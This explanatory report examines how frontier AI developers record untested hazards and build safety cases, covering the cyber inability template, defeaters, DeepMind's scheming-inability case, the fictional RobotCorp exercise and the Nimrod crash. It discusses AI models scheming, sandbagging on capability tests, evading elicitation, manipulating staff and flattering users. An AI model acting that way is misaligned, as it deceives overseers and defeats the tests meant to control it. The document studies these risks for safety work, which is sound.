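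OpenAI slowed Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. It had settled the question by the launch on 3 September, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model meets the Critical threshold and therefore has much stronger protections. If OpenAI had treated "not ruled out" as "low", it would have released its first model at that level with weaker protections.

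Mythos 5.1 is an example of a limited release, since Anthropic gives direct access only to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic released the more widely available Claude Fable 5.1 with its existing biological safeguards because the company was uncertain about the threshold for new weapons.

A rough calculation can help a developer choose. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has an untested ability that would cause a $1 billion loss. Safeguards would cost $10 million and prevent 80% of the loss, and a test would cost $2 million. If the developer tests first, it adds safeguards only if the test finds the ability.

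| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Release with no test or safeguards | 50 |
| Safeguards for everyone, no test | 20 |
| Test first, sensitivity of 0.8 | 20.4 |
| Test first, perfect test | 12.5 |

A perfect test is clearly worth having, because it usually lets the developer avoid unnecessary safeguards. But with a sensitivity of 0.8, testing first is slightly worse than adding the safeguards without testing, because the test would miss one dangerous model in five, which the developer would then release unprotected. When the only available test is weak, adding safeguards as a precaution can be better than relying on the test, even if the developer has time to run it.

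The calculation leaves out several things, such as the losses from delay and the chance that safeguards also block legitimate biologists. It also assumes that the safeguards stay in place, which they won't for an open-weight model. A developer that wants to publish the weights has little choice but to test first or wait.

Taking precautions against every conceivable hazard would stop all releases. A developer could limit them to hazards that would be severe and hard to reverse, and only where there is some evidence, such as high scores on related tests, that the model may have the ability to cause harm. For other hazards, it may be enough to monitor use after release and disclose the gap in testing. Precaution also needs a deadline for running the missing test. Otherwise, a developer that has already paid for safeguards has no reason to run it, and nobody will learn whether the safeguards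 are strong enough.

### Objections to publishing the gaps

Listing broad categories of untested hazards seems unlikely to help attackers much. Someone who wants help with a virus can simply ask the model, and can't tell from the word "untested" whether that will work. Details such as a named technique or a method that gets past a safeguard are more dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave these out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose a full report for the board and in some cases regulators, and a public summary that the auditor confirms is fair. The summary can still include a row for viruses without naming specific ones.

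Readers often skip caveats at the end of a long document, which is where Shanghai AI Lab put the gaps in its hacking tests. A limit is harder to miss when it is part of the result itself. "Heron 2 scored low on laboratory questions about bacteria" is only a few words longer than "Heron 2 scored low on biology", and a journalist who shortens it will probably keep "bacteria". A gap is also harder to ignore when it affects a decision, as in Larkfield's table, where the missing test blocks a product manager who wants to connect the model to biological design tools. A busy executive may still read only the headline, so the headline should never be broader than the test.

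A developer can use a rule to limit its list of untested hazards, which would otherwise be endless and useless. The list could include the hazards the developer considered and set aside, those that the relevant laws name, and the actors, subdomains and conditions next to the ones it tested. For most tests, this would come to perhaps 10 or 20 lines. The developer should also add a sentence saying that there may be hazards nobody has thought of. Yu and colleagues give the example of a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The test's makers could note that it excludes manipulation over several messages, which would help a company decide whether the result applies to its own chatbot.

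A more serious doubt is whether companies would act on such statements. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined 449 reports by governments, universities and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. They contained 1,120 findings, of which 211 were evidence of a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer. For 154 (86%) of the 179 that met the study's criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard. Governments and other policy bodies took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

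The 86% may include findings that companies fixed quietly, because a response counted only if the company documented it publicly and credited the finding. But outsiders can't tell a quiet fix from no fix. These findings were also warnings about hazards that somebody had found, and a company has even less reason to act on a note that nobody has looked for a hazard.

The Belfer Center compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in industries such as food, drugs and transport, and recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes. A developer could do the same for gaps in its own testing by giving every "untested" entry a deadline and a named person who can hold back the next release if the deadline passes. Otherwise an entry can stay untested through several releases, as happened to the three biological abilities that Shanghai AI Lab set aside.

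## How gaps in coverage appear in safety cases

An entry marked "untested" matters only if the release decision depends on it. A safety case should show that dependence, because its author has to write out every step from the test results to the conclusion that the system is acceptably safe. The simplest safety case for an AI model is an inability argument, in which the author claims that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. This argument relies directly on clean test results, so it is unsupported wherever the tests have gaps.

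When a safety case divides a broad claim into parts, the argument holds only if the parts cover the whole, and the statement that they do is called a completeness claim. For example, a landlord might claim that a house has no fire risk because inspections found the wiring, the boiler and the cooker safe. All three inspections can be correct, but the claim still fails if the house also has a wood stove.

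### From "no unacceptable cyber risk" to a test score

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out what an inability argument for hacking would look like, using a common format called claims, arguments, evidence. A claim is a statement about the world, and evidence is whatever supports a claim directly, such as a test score or an expert's opinion. An argument connects a claim to the claims or evidence that support it.

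The template relies mainly on decomposition, which divides a claim into smaller ones, and substitution, which replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to check. For example, substitution might replace "the model is bad at finding software flaws" with "the model failed these tasks". Each step needs a side-claim stating the condition under which it works. For a decomposition, the condition is that no smaller claim is missing.

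A full safety case would start with the claim that the whole system is safe and divide it by hazard domain. Goemans and colleagues develop only the claim that releasing the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They divide this into the claims that the model gives no uplift to people who carry out conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of novel attacks, meaning AI-enabled attacks unlike any known ones.

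For conventional attacks, the developer draws up risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, a person without technical expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer must test at least the "easiest" risk models, which require the least sophisticated abilities. Goemans and colleagues reason that an AI model too weak for these is unlikely to be dangerous in the others. This is a form of the argument from prerequisite skills, and uneven abilities weaken it in the same way.

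The developer then chooses proxy tasks that are safe to run and should predict the dangerous ability. The template uses exercises in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. The claim fails if the model raises the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" or higher. The argument ultimately rests on the result that the model did not score above the apprentice's level, and on a claim that the evaluators brought out the model's full ability.

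On the way down, the argument needs seven completeness claims.

| Step | What the author must claim | Support in the template | Gap that can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All risks to hazard domains | No major domain is missing, and the combined risk is acceptable | Outside assessments, hazard analysis | A whole domain |
| Cyberattacks to conventional and novel | Every attack is one or the other | None, since it is true by definition | None |
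| Conventional attacks to risk models | The list includes every risk model that matters | Outside research or review | An attacker, method or target |
| Risk model to proxy tasks | A model that fails the tasks poses no concern | Experts, experiments | Another route to the same attack |
| Quality of tasks to choice and threshold | Nothing else about the tasks matters | None | Tasks far shorter than real attacks |
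| Proxy tasks to ways of running them | The test set-ups suit the risk model | Experts | Help that appears only when people work with the model |
| Low score to lack of ability | Poor effort and sandbagging are the only causes of a misleadingly low score | None | A broken test server |

If the author leaves these claims out, the safety case appears to go straight from a test score to "no unacceptable cyber risk". Writing them down doesn't fill any gap in coverage, but it lets a reviewer challenge them. The claim about combined risk is easy to forget. If a developer accepts a 1% chance of disaster from each of ten independent hazards, the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 10%.

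The second row divides attacks into conventional and novel. Every attack fits one of these categories, but "novel" includes everything that nobody foresaw, and the template's support is weakest for this branch. Since no test can cover such attacks, Goemans and colleagues instead offer evidence of three things: monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. This evidence could show that the developer would respond to a new attack, but not that the model poses no risk of one.

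Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could arrive faster than the developer can respond, and that the developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a model. An open-weight model cannot be withdrawn at all. They call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for frontier AI safety cases.

OpenAI could no longer use this template for Astra, which meets its Critical threshold for hacking. The company has to argue that its safeguards are sufficient, and that argument must also include a claim that it has considered all the ways someone might get around them.

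### Writing down the doubts

A defeater is a specific doubt that would undermine a claim if it were correct. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) looked for defeaters in the cyber template and distinguished three types. Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help a novice hacker. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a novice who succeeded with the model's help. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence itself, such as a grader misreading the answers. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, even if sound, doesn't support the claim, such as real attacks looking nothing like the test. Coverage gaps are usually undercutting defeaters, since the test score can be accurate and still not support the claim.

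People who write a safety case for their own product tend to look for reasons why it is safe. Barrett and colleagues therefore want others to challenge the case, first staff at the same organisation who did not work on it and then outsiders. They cite a missile defence system in which external reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch.

They also provide a checklist. For completeness, it covers whether the team has considered how the AI interacts with surrounding systems, whether improvements could have side effects elsewhere, and whether separate safety cases make incompatible assumptions. For example, one team might assume that users have no software tools while another team's case depends on giving them some. For unknown hazards, it covers whether the team has acknowledged that some risks are inherently unpredictable, and they suggest a plan for monitoring them.

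A team could satisfy that entry by adding one sentence to the safety case. Another entry is harder to satisfy without doing any work. Barrett and colleagues suggest including at least one threat that is absent from the literature, to counter people's tendency to think only of familiar dangers. A reviewer can check whether the team has done this.

### Why 95% confidence needs 99.3%

Barrett and colleagues also calculated how much confidence a small part of the template could support. They used the claim that a developer could detect a new type of attack and take its model offline within seven days, with one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for switching the model off. Each stage has a piece of evidence and a side-claim, for example that a rehearsal of the shutdown resembled a real emergency. A final side-claim is that no time passes between the stages, which makes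 seven judgements in all.

The claim needs all seven to hold. If they are independent, the overall confidence is their product, so for 95% overall, each judgement needs a confidence p such that

p⁷ = 0.95

If overall confidence is the product of the confidences in seven judgements, each judgement needs about 99.3% confidence for the total to reach 95% (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With illustrative confidences of 60 to 90% in the separate judgements, the product is only about 17%. A complete safety case has many more judgements, and fifty at 99.3% each would give about 70%.

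The parts are probably not independent, because the same staff and budget may support all three stages. This dependence raises the overall confidence in an argument that needs every part to hold. If all seven judgements were certain to hold or fail together, the overall confidence would be 99.3%. A second method adds up the doubts, which gives 1 − 7 × 0.007, or 95.1%. This is a minimum that holds however the parts are related, although Barrett and colleagues say that the method also assumes independence. The independence assumption therefore makes little difference here. The difficulty is reaching 99.3% confidence in a judgement such as whether executives would switch off a profitable model within a day.

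The calculation also gives authors a reason to leave out completeness claims. Suppose six parts of an argument have a confidence of 99.3% each, and the seventh is a completeness claim with a confidence of 80%. The overall confidence is 77%. If the author omits the completeness claim, it rises to 96%, although the system has not changed. Barrett and colleagues recognise that any extra claim with some doubt attached lowers the total, so a more thorough case can look worse. The developers of the method they used advise against taking its absolute values seriously and recommend it for comparing arguments and finding weak points.

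Barrett and colleagues estimated how likely the template's eight defeaters were to hold by using a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, each playing an expert such as an economist or a policy analyst. In an earlier trial with 100 forecasting questions, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of human forecasters. The panel assigned probabilities between 62% and 73% to seven of the defeaters and 19% to the eighth, which was that a model could scheme its way past training meant to reveal its abilities. The answers varied little between runs, but copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The panel also rated only defeaters that had already been identified.

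### Which doubts to settle first, and what executives see

A team rarely has time to investigate every defeater at once. Barrett and colleagues would begin with those that threaten the logic of the argument, followed by those that would force the widest changes to the argument or the system. They rank the rest with a score that, with all its weights set to 1, is

priority = (probability + impact) ÷ effort

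Probability is the chance that a doubt is justified, and impact is how much confidence in the main claim would rise if the team refuted the doubt. Effort is a rough rating between 0 and 1. The first two doubts in the table come from their example, and the third is invented. The last column shows the result of multiplying probability and impact instead of adding them.

| Doubt | Probability | Impact | Effort | Score | Score if multiplied |
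|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attacks go unnoticed for weeks | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 | 0.10 |
| Executives ignore the shutdown procedure | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| A likely but trivial fault | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 1.52 | 0.02 |

Adding probability and impact ranks the trivial fault first, because the probabilities are so much larger than the impacts. Barrett and colleagues notice this difference in size and recommend checking how sensitive the ranking is to the weights, but multiplying the two numbers seems better.

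Under these rules, the team should address a doubt about a missing hazard first, because it threatens the logic of a decomposition. The rules have this effect only if the safety case contains the claim that the decomposition is complete. Without that claim, the doubt doesn't contradict anything in the document, and the team may give it a low score as a general worry that would take enormous effort to resolve.

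For executives, Barrett and colleagues recommend a simple graphic that shows at least the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the numerical confidence. The text should define "unacceptable risk" in money or lives. It should also give the chance of harm rather than the chance of safety, because people take more risks when they read "90% safe" than "10% unsafe". The advice is sensible, but none of the four items shows coverage. A safety case that considered only novices and conventional attacks could score well on all of them, so the graphic should also show what the case excludes.

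### How Google DeepMind stated its scope

Google DeepMind has published a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The company claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm this way when used internally. It argues that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of what it is and how people oversee it. Tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both.

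*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the company had named the limits of its claim but had not defined most of them precisely. Six people worked on the review for about a day a week over three months, in a project led by Stephen Barrett.

| Limit | What remained unclear |
|---|---|
| "Severe harm" | How much harm counts as severe |
| "Internal deployment" | Whether this means a few teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
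| The model | Whether this includes tools, long-term memory and other added software |
| Scheming | Whether the case covers people who misuse a scheming model |
| Duration | What new behaviour would make the case invalid |

The reviewers had to define severe harm themselves, as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They also couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to release the model or had written it only as research. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report does state that it covers only a few salient catastrophic risks, but readers still have to work out which others the company considered.

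The first branch of Google DeepMind's argument implicitly claims that every route from scheming to severe harm requires stealth and situational awareness. The reviewers looked for counterexamples. Two past software failures caused large losses without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

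CrowdStrike is the stronger example, because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. Both were accidents, but the CrowdStrike case shows that a single accepted change can cause severe harm before anyone stops it. Google DeepMind had supported its claim mainly by comparing AI with human employees, whom ordinary oversight has usually prevented from sabotaging the company, but an argument this important needs better evidence.

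The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model performed poorly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. They praised Google DeepMind for publishing its tests and some of its doubts, which they needed to examine the argument in this detail.

### Eighteen doubts about an invented company

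In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried to reuse Google DeepMind's argument for a fictional customer, RobotCorp, in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. RobotCorp makes robots that work beside people and wants a Gemini 2.5 agent to write the robots' software. Its safety case claims that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

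One of the 18 defeaters the team listed is that the claims about stealth and situational awareness rest on the same method, performance on proxy tasks. The argument needs only one of these claims to be true, so the second appears to serve as a backup. Suppose each set of tests has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that the model lacks the ability. If the errors are independent, both conclusions are wrong 4% of the time. But if there is a 10% chance that a flaw in the shared method spoils both, they are both wrong about 11% of the time, even though each error rate is still 20%. The shared cause of error weakens the backup here, although it made the total stronger in the seven-part argument.

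Another defeater is that nobody derived the figure of 1 in 10,000. The team still divided it, allotting half to harm from human malice, a quarter to mistakes by the agent and a quarter to scheming. It left malice and mistakes to separate safety cases outside the project, so three-quarters of the permitted risk had no supporting argument. The remaining quarter, 1 in 40,000, was meant to cover scheming both through the robots' software and through direct attacks on RobotCorp's own systems. But the claim about the robots' software uses all of it, which leaves nothing for direct attacks. The exercise was unfinished by design, so these gaps don't discredit the method, but they show how easily a precise number can be carried into the lower-level claims of an argument before anyone has evidence for it.

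The RobotCorp case also includes the completeness claim "All residual risks identified". The team objected that working with the agent may change employees' behaviour in ways nobody can foresee. It rated this doubt as severe and concluded that neither more evidence nor better arguments could remove it.

The team found more specific gaps by comparing the case with British government guidance on employees who betray their organisations. The case had not considered that an AI agent might manipulate staff or help an outsider get into the company's systems. Guidance from a neighbouring field is an easy way to find hazards that a safety case has missed, because people with different concerns wrote it.

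### Starting from hazards

Safety engineers have developed their methods since Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. An engineer first describes the system and its surroundings, then identifies the hazards, and only then assesses and reduces the risks. The work begins during design and continues until the system is retired. An AI safety case usually starts from the dangerous abilities a finished model might have, and the argument for releasing the model is that tests did not find them.

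Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines. An engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests with birds are only one part of the evidence. An AI developer that worked this way would also record, for example, whether it had removed weapons information from the training data. They find a related fault in the cyber template's branch on novel attacks, which places evidence directly under the claim with no argument to connect them.

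Feakins and colleagues also ask who decides which hazards count. Many AI safety cases consider only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The researchers ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes hazardous only when the damage reaches that level. A safety case limited to catastrophes would not have covered the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

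A safety case that starts with a list of hazards can still miss some. In an illustrative example, Feakins and colleagues support the claim that a system "does not lead to catastrophic impact" by examining two hazards, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction. Engineers have many chances to add a missed hazard because they keep a hazard log throughout a system's life, but a developer that writes its safety case just before release has only one chance.

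Barnett and Thiergart propose in *Declare and Justify* that developers be required to justify the assumptions behind their tests, which would make completeness claims explicit. They list ten assumptions, three about existing models and seven about forecasting future ones. The first in each group is that evaluators have considered every relevant threat. As with elicitation, they expect this to be easier to justify for human misuse than for an AI system that acts on its own.

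Outside experts would review the justifications, and without an adequate one, a test result would support no conclusion beyond the test itself. In the cyber template, Goemans and colleagues assume two completeness claims, one about the quality of the tasks and one about the causes of a low score. A developer would have to defend both. Nobody can prove that a list of threats is complete, so reviewers would probably have to judge the search for threats instead, by asking who carried it out, how long it took, and whether it was still turning up new threats at the end.

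### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he said that fuel had leaked and an exposed hot pipe had ignited it.

The Nimrod aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up its safety case with a team from the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the inquiry's finding that the work took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000. Yet *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) concluded that the safety case "missed the key dangers".

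The inquiry's summary, which the training company Parallel Project Training reproduces in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, reports that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". It describes a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and says the safety case became a "tickbox" exercise.

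Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's finding that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. That judgement has the benefit of hindsight, but engineers could have found the dangerous arrangement of fuel and heat by inspecting the aircraft.

The most useful lesson for AI is that recording a gap doesn't close it. The Nimrod's safety case marked some hazards "Open" or "Unclassified", the equivalent of "untested", and the aircraft kept flying despite the presence of an independent adviser. People believed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", and AI developers may likewise take comfort from the lack of disasters with earlier models. That record is weaker evidence for AI than it was for the Nimrod, because a new model can have abilities that no earlier one had.

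Other parts of the comparison with the Nimrod don't work. An aircraft has a known set of parts, and an engineer can trace where the fuel runs, but an evaluator can't yet inspect a model and find the part that would help a hacker. A model also has a far wider range of uses, and some of its users search for dangerous ones. A developer that took four years over a safety case would finish it long after the model was obsolete. The Nimrod is also well known because it crashed, so we can't use it to estimate how often safety cases have prevented accidents.

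### Whether the structure exposes gaps or hides them

Critics worry that a formal argument makes a weak conclusion look rigorous. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely confirm what somebody has already decided. They also report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that an argument may be coherent only because its authors left out awkward facts or drew the system's boundaries too narrowly. They worry that AI tools will make this worse by producing coherent documents that no person understands.

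A developer that releases a model without a safety case makes the same assumptions but doesn't write them down. When Google DeepMind published its argument, outsiders could identify the premise about stealth and look for exceptions to it. Readers had much less to check in the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the companies often did not explain how they got from the scores to their verdicts. On this evidence, safety cases do more to expose gaps than to hide them, provided that people with no stake in the release examine them. The evidence is thin, though, since it comes mainly from one company's argument and an invented case.

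The structure is also more useful when a doubt can change the decision. In the RobotCorp exercise, the team first asked whether the company could deploy the agent. After finding defeaters it could not resolve, it limited the agent to one team's programming work, added controls, and changed the question to whether RobotCorp should pay for more development and testing. The Nimrod programme's managers had a list of open hazards but made no comparable change. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Lord Cullen, who led an inquiry into a British rail disaster, as saying that safety cases were meant as "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves".

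The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four months of one person's full-time work, while some testers now get only days with a model before its release. But the reviewers found several of the most basic problems very early. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case quickly and asked for the missing information. Even a reviewer with two days could ask how much harm counts as severe, who will use the model and with which tools, and which hazards the authors considered but left out.
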